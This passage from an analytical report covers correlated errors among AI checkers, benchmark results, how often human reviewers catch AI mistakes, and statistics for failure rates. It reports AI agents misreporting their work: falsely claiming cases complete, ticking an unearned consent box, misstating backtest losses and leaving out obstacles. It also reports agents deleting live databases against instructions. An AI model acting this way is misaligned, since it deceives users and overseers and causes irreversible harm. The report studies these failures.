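so a majority vote reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and two of the checkers add nothing. The middle column below shows a case in between. Something misleads every checker on 5% of the work, such as an ambiguous rule, and their other errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
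|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Majority of nine is wrong | 0.09% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Three checkers are wrong when they all agree | 0.1% | 5.8% | 10% |

When checkers make errors independently, a unanimous vote is almost always right. In the middle case, a unanimous vote is wrong about one time in 17, and adding six more checkers barely helps. The column that applies can't be identified from the votes on a single piece of work.

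A firm that fears bad work more than delay could require all three checkers to approve. If their errors were independent, 0.1% of bad work would get through, but in the middle case 5% would. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The fitted model can help a firm choose how many approvals to require when wrong approvals and wrong rejections are not equally harmful.

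A majority vote can still be reliable when the same problem affects every checker. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a committee of checkers grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances push its members below 50% accuracy. A large committee will still almost always be right if a bad scan lowers every checker's accuracy from 95% to 70%. But if a misleading clause lowers it to 40%, adding checkers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

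Shared errors can also affect many users at once. If 1,000 accountants each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule, about ten will misread it. If they all instead rely on one AI system with a 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 1% chance that all their clients are affected and a 99% chance that none are. Each client faces the same risk either way, but with the shared system an insurer could receive claims from all 1,000 firms together. The developer can, however, correct the system for everyone in one update.

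Using different systems only partly avoids this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants received no interview. If every firm had ranked them at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable for every firm, since all the firms had the same job description. But if the models misjudged a good applicant for a shared reason, the next firm might make the same mistake.

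### One model's coding habits

The 20 contest scripts that Perrett and colleagues collected show how often a single AI model can repeat a mistake. Twelve of the scripts in the published code attempt the weighting methods from scratch. Eleven of those 12 assumed linear relationships, although the datasets varied in how nonlinear they were, according to the contest instructions. Eleven also calculated their margins of error from 200 random resamples of the data, fewer than the 1,000 that the researchers consider the minimum. All three scripts that crashed had the same bug. They requested predictions for categories missing from the data used to fit the statistical model.

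Someone who reran the model until several weighting scripts agreed would therefore mostly have collected scripts that wrongly assumed linear relationships. The harm from this assumption varied enormously. The scripts that made it included both mediocre ones and the four with typical errors above 1,000 standard deviations.

Perrett and colleagues attribute the disasters mainly to misapplied weighting formulas, although they criticise one script for a step that they accept in another. The code also suggests a simpler difference. An untreated person with an estimated probability p of treatment gets a weight of

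p / (1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 50%, 99 when it is 99%, and about a million when it is 99.9999%. The four worst scripts put no cap on this weight. Three of the four mediocre ones capped p at 99%, and the fourth took a weighted average, which can't leave the range of the data. A single missing safeguard may therefore explain much of the difference between a poor estimate and an absurd one.

### How often different models make the same mistake

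Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in all. On one set of exam questions with four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, in which most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because better models no longer make easy, idiosyncratic mistakes, and the questions they still miss have a tempting wrong answer.

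The overlap can be even greater on specialised questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

The average model scored about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Voting would therefore help a user who doesn't know which model is best, and identifying the best model requires questions with known answers. So Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong.

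Some shared errors in such a test stem from the questions rather than the models. All 15 models missed the same five questions. One depended on a document the models did not receive, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard approximation is

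n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72% of 1,000 sentence pairs, but would have been right on about 94% if the models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

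In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading recommendations, the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models had a correlation of 0.96. Their three votes were therefore equivalent to only 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

The average correlation between models' errors can understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The observed share is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Neither taking a vote among the models nor sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly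 can solve a problem that every model misses, so the share of such problems limits the accuracy of both methods.

A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how much that helps. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both are wrong is

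p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Among 15 openly available models, one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity gave a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two checkers each had a 10% error rate, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of cases in which both are wrong only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would reduce that share to 2.0%.

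Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second way of reading the models, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A buyer should therefore usually care more about a checker's accuracy than about who made it.

They also describe a check that needs no answer key. A tester asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Depending on the test, the check detected between 5% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted.

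People share errors too. In Kohli's study, ten people's votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. These figures probably overstate their independence, because the study defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

Forecasting allows another comparison, because outcomes eventually show who was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research cited in the study. Forecasters who think alone may differ more than colleagues with the same training and templates. In the finance study by Huang and colleagues, many human teams made the same averaging mistake, which the AI runs avoided.

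### Good outcomes by an invalid route

A shared error is harder to catch if the result looks right. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests AI agents on helping patients get care, for example by arranging a new walker. It uses 47 simulated cases based on real ones, and experienced advocates specified the required outcomes and prohibited actions for each. A program checks each step as the agent takes it. The agent must have the patient's permission where required and must base its statements on sources it has consulted. A strict pass requires the agent to achieve every required outcome without breaking any rule, so each rule is a gating condition.

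Across 14 models, 921 runs reached all the required outcomes, but the model broke at least one rule in 254 of them. In most of those 254, the model lacked a necessary permission. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, reaching all the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but it did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%. It broke a rule in 36% of its completed runs, compared with 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

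One case would have looked like a success to someone who checked only the outcome. A patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed Opus 5 to contact his primary care office and to sign a consent form for that office. The agent ticked a box stating that he had reviewed how to withdraw his consent, though it had never discussed this with him. It then gave his date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic and told the clinic that his consent covered the appointment.

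These failures recurred across runs. When a model missed a permission in a case, 68% of the time it missed it in at least two of its three runs. Different models also missed the same permissions. In seven hard cases, 52 runs reached the outcomes but none passed strictly, almost always because of one particular permission in each case. All 16 runs that obtained the scooter made the same false statement on the consent form.

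Rule-breaking runs took six more steps on average than valid runs by the same model on the same case, so the agents were evidently not breaking rules to save effort. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route that satisfied the rules, their strict pass rates rose from 30% and 44% to 92% and 97%.

Checking every step shows which rules an agent broke and when, but not how serious each breach was. A run fails whether the agent wrongly ticks a box or leaks a medical record. The program also doesn't check 134 rules of conduct that require judgement, so the agent may have broken some of them in runs that passed.

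### Reports that nobody could verify

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses programs to check finished work. In the test, an AI agent talks to a simulated investor who has a trading strategy in mind and reveals the details only when asked. The agent must find its own data and run a backtest, which estimates how the strategy would have performed in the past. It may not use data from after a set date, because a strategy that draws on future prices looks better than it is.

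Four agents and a model without tools made 30 attempts each. The simulated investor accepted 35 of the 150 results, and all 35 failed at least one program check. Many had several faults:

- In 29, the agent supplied no record of its trades or no prices, so nobody could recalculate the returns it reported.
- In 15, it used data from after the cutoff, or made trades before the signal that should have triggered them.
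- In 15, it delivered a different strategy from the one the investor wanted.

One agent bought stocks that had recently risen, although the investor wanted stocks that had recently fallen. It reported that the largest loss from a peak was 18.96%, but according to its own figures the loss was 21.91%, above the investor's 20% limit.

An LLM judge working alone would have accepted 17 of the 35 results. Ten of those 17 failed only checks that recalculate or audit the results from the delivered files, so even an attentive reader of the report could have missed the problem. The simulated investor's opinion was still informative, because the accepted results averaged 50.8 out of 100 for quality, compared with 21.0 for the agents' other results.

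None of the 150 attempts passed every check, partly because the test was demanding. Two completeness checks ruled out nearly every attempt. Without them, two attempts would have passed, even though their reported returns did not match their trades. The agents also had only five minutes per turn, and 70% of their turns ran out of time.

When a trade record is missing, nobody can verify the return, but it may still be correct. A program could rebuild the returns for five accepted results, and none matched the report. Two finance experts reviewed 60 failed attempts and attributed 53 to the agent, three to the simulated investor and four to the grading. An agent that could remember feedback from earlier attempts eventually passed all ten tasks, but it took a median of 34.5 attempts per task.

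### Warnings and obstacles left out

Recalculation can't detect advice that is correct but incomplete. In Surge AI's condo case, Astra assessed both sale dates correctly but left out the deadline for selling. The client had moved out in August 2024, and an owner must have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The omission could be expensive if the sale fell through and she tried again a year later.

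A grader who only compared the answer with the question would have passed it. As with the medical omissions in NOHARM, finding the fault takes an expert who knows what the answer should have included. Surge AI chose the case as an illustration, so it can't show how common such omissions are.

In the condo case, Opus 5.5 gave the warning that the other model missed, so a client who consulted both would have learned of the deadline. A majority vote among three systems would discard a warning that only one gave, so it makes more sense to collect every warning and have someone assess them. Opus was not always the safer adviser, however. In another Surge AI case, it told a separating couple that they were not legally married, without verifying this, and based its retirement advice on that assumption.

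An agent can also fail to report problems it had during its work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models sometimes failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Suppose an agent has to reconcile twelve bank statements, cannot open one of them, and reconciles the other eleven. If it mentions the problem, the user can send the file again. If it doesn't, the missing statement is a silent failure, even if every figure in the report is correct.

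In BABA-Bench, reviewers checked for a similar problem by comparing the agents' final reports with what the agents had achieved. Of 717 reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. The share of false claims was 12% for Opus 5 and 70% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are approximate because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify the reports.

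Human advocates also forget permissions and close cases too early, but BABA-Bench has no human results for comparison. The original case records describe what the human advocates did, so researchers could grade those advocates by the same rules.

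## Whether human review catches severe errors

A severe error may create only some extra work if someone notices it before a client relies on it. But a reviewer's time costs money, and reviewers miss some errors. The failure rate a firm can tolerate from an AI system therefore depends partly on the people who check its work.

### The cost of checking

To estimate what GDPval's tasks would cost with AI help, Patwardhan and colleagues imagined an expert who asks a model for one attempt, reviews it, and does the job from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough. The expected cost is

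C = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the review, w is the model's win rate and H is the cost of the expert's own work. On the 220 published tasks, H averaged $361 and R averaged $86. GPT-5 cost about $0.76 to run and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected cost was

0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307.

That is $54 less than the expert would cost alone, or 1.18 times cheaper. Without review or rework, the AI's version would have been 474 times cheaper.

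The review takes 109 minutes on average, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes the job itself takes. A model therefore has to win about 24% of its comparisons for its use to cover the cost of the review. GPT-4o won 12.5%, so using it would have raised the cost of the work by about 11%.

The researchers don't count ties as wins, but the 39% figure almost exactly matches the combined share of wins and ties that OpenAI later reported for GPT-5. With the later figure for wins alone, 35.5%, the saving would be $41.

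The formula overstates the cost of using GPT-5 in one respect, because it assumes the expert redoes every losing deliverable, including the many that other experts considered usable. If the expert redid only the roughly 18% that were bad or catastrophic, the cost would fall to about $152. But the formula also assumes that the expert can tell which deliverables are good enough. GDPval's graders could compare the AI's work with a professional's, which makes an omission much easier to notice. A reviewer in an office usually has only the AI's version.

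Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, which lowers the cost to about $222. This assumes every attempt has the same 39% chance of success. If GPT-5 fails on the same tasks every time, the expert will keep paying to review attempts at those tasks without ever getting a usable result.

### Adding the errors that review misses

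The researchers acknowledge that their analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. As an illustration, one can extend their formula with a term for expected loss:

C = M + R + (1 − w)H + smL,

where s is the severe error rate, m is the chance that the review misses a severe error, and L is the loss if it does. Suppose s is 1% and m is 10%. A severe error then gets through once in 1,000 jobs, and the $54 saving disappears if each one costs about $54,000.

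The table shows how large a loss would cancel the saving under other assumptions. The 1.8% is GPT-5's catastrophic failure rate, estimated from GDPval's severity ratings.

| Chance that review misses the error | 1% severe error rate | 1.8% severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $54,000 | $30,000 |
| 35% | $15,400 | $8,600 |
| 65% | $8,300 | $4,600 |

The saving is safe for product descriptions and meeting summaries, where hardly any error could cost $4,600, but not for tax returns or drug prescriptions, where one easily could.

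A fair comparison should also include the expert's own mistakes. Suppose an expert working alone lets through a severe error once in 2,000 jobs. With GPT-5's help, the expert still does 61% of the jobs and lets through severe errors at the same rate on those. In the first example above, the loss per severe error that cancels the saving would then rise from $54,000 to about $67,000.

### How often reviewers catch AI errors

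Experiments with doctors suggest that a 10% miss rate is optimistic. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to check 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Some evidently edited a draft but left the error in. Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error, although 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

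The errors in that study were planted, whereas *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that an AI system made by itself. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, looked at the system's answer and its sources, and then kept or changed their own answer. With the system's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

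The published counts imply that the system's advice was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians had the right answer in 48 of those 92 before they saw the advice and in 31 afterwards, so about two-thirds of the system's errors ended in a wrong final answer.

Overtrust explains only some of these failures. In 44 of the 92 decisions, the physician had been wrong from the start. Physicians working unaided were right 52% of the time on the questions the system got wrong, compared with 73% on the others, so the system tended to fail on questions that physicians also found harder.

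In the other 48 decisions, the physician knew the right answer and the system contradicted it. The physicians gave up their answer in 17 of these. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the system, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and it suggests that a plausible citation can make an error much harder to catch.

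Reviewers can also fail to notice that a tool has become unreliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. As the researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked. Still, every AI answer in the last round was wrong, so the physicians overruled the system more than half the time in that round.

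Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with the faulty advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without deliberate errors, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. But no group lacked access to AI, so part of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled.

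Experience helps reviewers catch wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Few of these experiments separate severe errors from minor ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites one that does, a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more low-severity problems than developers without that help, but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. The AI reviews had redirected their attention. Counting the problems without separating them by severity would have made the AI reviews look more useful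 than they were.

All these miss rates come from simulations, and the rates in ordinary work could be higher or lower. Doctors may be more careful with real patients. But the researchers planted errors in a fifth to a half of the material, and a reviewer who meets a severe error once in 100 jobs has much less reason to stay alert.

### Good advice that doctors left out

Wu and colleagues' randomised study in the 2026 version of NOHARM shows another way review can fail. They recruited 101 American physicians in general fields such as family medicine, and each wrote treatment plans for six cases. For two cases the physicians could use only conventional resources such as internet searches, for two they had a chat assistant based on GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resources they liked. An LLM judge scored the 606 plans with NOHARM's severity-weighted measure.

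Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored below many AI systems working alone. The researchers read the conversations and found that the assistant had often suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out. Physicians who used the assistant sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the assistant's, so each had thought of things that the other missed.

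Review can therefore remove good advice as well as bad. The extended cost formula has no term for this because it assumes that a reviewer can only prevent losses. A doctor who drops a vital test from a sound AI plan makes a severe error of omission, which a benchmark that tests the AI system alone can't detect.

The study probably overstates how much the physicians left out, because steps they took for granted often counted as omissions, as in NOHARM's 2025 comparison with doctors. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The physicians who chose to use AI did much better than those who didn't, but they may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

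Other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of diagnosis and treatment in which doctors with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone. In the dermatology study, the system was right in 87.5% of decisions, and the physicians who consulted it were right in 82.6%. Review lowered average accuracy, at least for these tasks, though the physicians also caught about a third of the system's errors.

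### Making review better

Having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer, as is commonly proposed, did not help in the heart sound experiment. When every AI answer was wrong, physicians who committed to an answer first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians and planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light averaged ratings from three AI models from different families, so it could show green for an error that all three share.

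AI systems can also do the reviewing. Wu and colleagues had models check and revise each other's treatment plans. This helped only when a strong model made the final revision. Models that reviewed a plan from another company's model scored 2.6 points higher than models that reviewed their own.

The law may discourage doctors from overruling AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research that found doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they do. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes a 2024 Federation of State Medical Boards policy that holds physicians accountable for any harm from their use of AI, including harm from following bad advice.

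### Errors that reached courts and live databases

Court records show that severe errors also get past professionals outside experiments. In 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned a lawyer at the firm Morgan & Morgan for permitting motions that cited eight non-existent cases, according to a later ruling quoted by AEI, an American think tank. The firm's own AI platform had invented them. When the lawyer applied to appear in a new case in another court, a judge there cited the sanction.

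Specialised tools don't prevent errors from reaching court. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw (*United States v. Farris*, described in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*).

Citation errors are among the easier ones to catch because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. But the amount of checking is growing. *Legal Hallucination*, which tested eight generations of ChatGPT on 92 drafting requests, found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Software could do some of this checking. According to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, models are getting better at verifying citations but still make too many mistakes for court use, partly because they lack access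 to many legal opinions.

Some of the worst failures in software involved no human review. Rabanser and colleagues cite news reports that an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Perrett and colleagues cite an April 2026 Guardian report of a similar case, in which an agent running on Claude deleted a firm's entire database. Reviewing the finished work could not have prevented either loss, because the data had already been deleted.

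Incidents like these prove that such failures happen, but not how often. Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers draft with AI, or how many invented citations they remove before filing. A rise in reported cases could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges have started looking for invented citations. Errors that are easy to prove are also more likely to be reported. A judge can establish that a cited case does not exist, but a missing argument or an overlooked deadline may never be noticed.

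### Why autonomy raises the standard

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an AI system needs to be more reliable the more it acts on its own. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's output before using it, but when an AI customer service agent issues a refund or cancels a booking, its output is the final action. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a passenger in 2024 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

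Human review surely lowers the standard a system must meet, but how much depends on the share of severe errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a firm will tolerate one severe error in 10,000 jobs. A system working alone can then make at most one severe error in 10,000 jobs. If a reviewer catches 90% of severe errors, the system can make one in 1,000. If the reviewer catches only a third, roughly as in the dermatology study, the system can make only about one in 6,700, so the standard is hardly lower than it would be without a reviewer.

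Human review may catch more errors from programming assistants than from medical ones, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a doctor reading a treatment plan has no such test. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks identical to a complete one, and that people may check less carefully as systems become more accurate.

They also expect case-by-case review to become less common. AI systems produce more recommendations than clinicians can check, so health systems are moving towards having clinicians supervise and audit the AI instead of approving each recommendation. An audit can reveal a recurring error and protect later patients, but it may come too late for the patients whose cases were audited.

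Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use, much as regulators certify an aircraft before it enters service. They warn that a good score is not enough, because developers can optimise for the metrics without fixing the underlying faults. An agent that passes would still need monitoring and human oversight.

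## How far measured failure rates can be trusted

To enforce a limit such as one severe error in 1,000 jobs, an organisation has to know how often a system makes severe errors. Evaluators estimate that rate from a limited number of tasks, and some of the tasks and grades are faulty.

### The error bar on an average

Suppose a system passes 70% of 220 tasks. On another 220 tasks of the same kind, it would probably pass slightly more or slightly fewer. The standard error measures how much an average varies in this way. For n independent tasks whose scores have a standard deviation s, it is

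SE = s / √n,

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. In this example s is about 46 points, so the standard error is 3.1 points and the interval runs from about 64% to 76%. Halving its width would take four times as many tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how AI evaluators should use such statistics, and Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) summarises the advice. One recommendation is to calculate clustered standard errors when questions are related, treating each related group as a unit. Ten questions about the same passage of text provide less information than ten about different passages, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On popular benchmarks, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones, which is like having less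 than a ninth as many questions.

In GDPval, for example, the 1,980 comparisons for each model cover only 220 tasks, five from each occupation. The table shows the margin of error for a win rate near 50% under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Independent results | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons are independent | 1,980 | ±2.2 points |
| The nine comparisons for a task always agree | 220 | ±6.6 points |
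| The 45 comparisons for an occupation always agree | 44 | ±14.8 points |

The true margin lies between these extremes. Agreement within occupations matters mainly for drawing conclusions about occupations outside the benchmark. Even then, the calculation is only a rough guide, because OpenAI chose the occupations by total wages and not at random.

Comparisons between two models can be more precise than their separate error bars suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks. According to Anthropic, the question scores of leading models usually correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. If two models each have a standard error of 3.1 points and their scores correlate at 0.5, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 4.4. Even so, an evaluator would need about 1,800 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models that pass about 70% of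 tasks.

None of these error bars describes the worst cases. The system in the earlier example scores 78 on 88% of tasks and 20 on the rest, for an average of 71. A system that scores 52 on half of the tasks and 90 on the other half has the same average, and on 100 tasks both have a margin of about ±3.7 points. But if the usability line is 50, only the first system ever fails, on 12% of tasks. Testing on 10,000 tasks would shrink the margins to about ±0.4 points, and a reader who saw only the averages and margins still couldn't tell the systems apart.

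### This benchmark or all such tasks

An error bar also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and another part of the standards agency NIST. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the benchmark's questions, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A client whose tax return is not in the benchmark cares about generalised accuracy.

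The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy are often the same number, but generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark might contain unusually easy or hard questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An interval based on s/√n is valid for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide for benchmark accuracy.

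If an evaluator runs each of n tasks k times, the standard error for generalised accuracy is

SE = √((B + W/k) / n),

where B is the variance between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second part. For benchmark accuracy, B drops out. The table applies this to 100 tasks and the two systems compared earlier, which both succeed 80% of the time.

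| Standard error | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised accuracy, one run | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Generalised accuracy, five runs | 1.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Benchmark accuracy, one run | 4.0 points | 0 |
| Benchmark accuracy, five runs | 1.8 points | 0 |

For the system on the right, running every task four more times would not reduce the standard error for generalised accuracy, but adding 400 new tasks would cut it to 1.8 points.

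The main kind of variance differs between real tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and one about whether logical arguments were valid, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Compared with the logic questions, the models' performance on the table questions varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to another. Adding new questions would therefore be relatively more useful for the tables, and repeating runs would be relatively more useful for the logic.

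Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability. In tests with 22 AI systems on three benchmarks, the model often gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simpler methods did. It requires more assumptions about the data, but evaluators can check some of them.

All these methods treat the benchmark's tasks as a fair sample of the wider population of tasks, which they may not be. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 400 private tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine, and on 100 public tasks in the same fields. Nine of the ten scored lower on the public set. GPT-5 lost only 1.3 points, but GPT-5.1 lost 11.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 11.9. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5.1 was 7.6 points on the private set and 17.5 on the public set, although the ranking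 of the ten models hardly changed.

Repeated runs could not have revealed this. Bencheck and colleagues ran every task eight times, and a task's score typically varied by about nine points between runs. Over 400 tasks and eight runs, that variation adds only about 0.2 points of uncertainty to the average. A reader who took 0.2 points as the whole margin of error would have badly mispredicted the models' performance on the public tasks.

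### What a clean record can prove

The usual formula fails for rare errors. If a system makes no severe errors in 220 tasks, the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A better method is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean record implausible. The chance of no severe errors in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

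p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model has no catastrophic failures on GDPval's 220 published tasks, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true catastrophic failure rate is about 1.4%. (A two-sided 95% interval would run up to 1.7%.) This result would therefore show only a modest improvement on GPT-5's estimated rate of 1.8%.

| Tasks without a severe error | Highest plausible rate | Benchmark of this size |
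|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | FrontierFinance |
| 100 | 3.0% | NOHARM's original cases |
| 220 | 1.4% | GDPval's published tasks |
| 1,320 | 0.23% | GDPval's full set |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | |

To show that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 jobs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tasks without one. A single severe error raises the requirement to about 4,700 tasks, and two raise it to about 6,300. Experts took over 2.5 hours on average to grade a *FrontierFinance* workbook, so grading 3,000 of them would take one person nearly four years full-time.

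A system whose severe error rate is below the limit can also fail such a test. With a true rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it would complete 3,000 tasks without a severe error only 22% of the time. With a rate of one in 10,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

Measuring more common failures takes fewer tasks, but ten is still very few. GPT-5.4's two rebuilds in ten FrontierFinance workbooks gave an interval of 3% to 56% for the true rate. Two or more rebuilds would be rare if the true rate were 3%, and two or fewer would be equally rare if it were 56%. Measuring a 20% rebuild rate to within five percentage points would take about 250 workbooks.

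A record with no failures is also weaker evidence of a low failure rate when the tasks are related. If GDPval's five tasks per occupation always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 44 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are observed would rise from 1.4% to 6.6%.

Running each task many times makes up for a shortage of tasks only if severe errors occur at random, regardless of the task. Five runs of 220 tasks produce 1,100 results, which would then lower the limit to 3/1,100, or about 0.27%. If a system makes a given error on every attempt or never, as Astra did with the condo deadline, the limit is still 1.4%. Repeated runs do help to find intermittent errors. An error that occurs in 20% of attempts at a task has a 67% chance of appearing at least once in five runs.

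### Experts who disagree

These calculations assume that graders recognise failures. To measure agreement between graders in GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is one minus the difference between two scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement between the expert graders averaged 70.8%.

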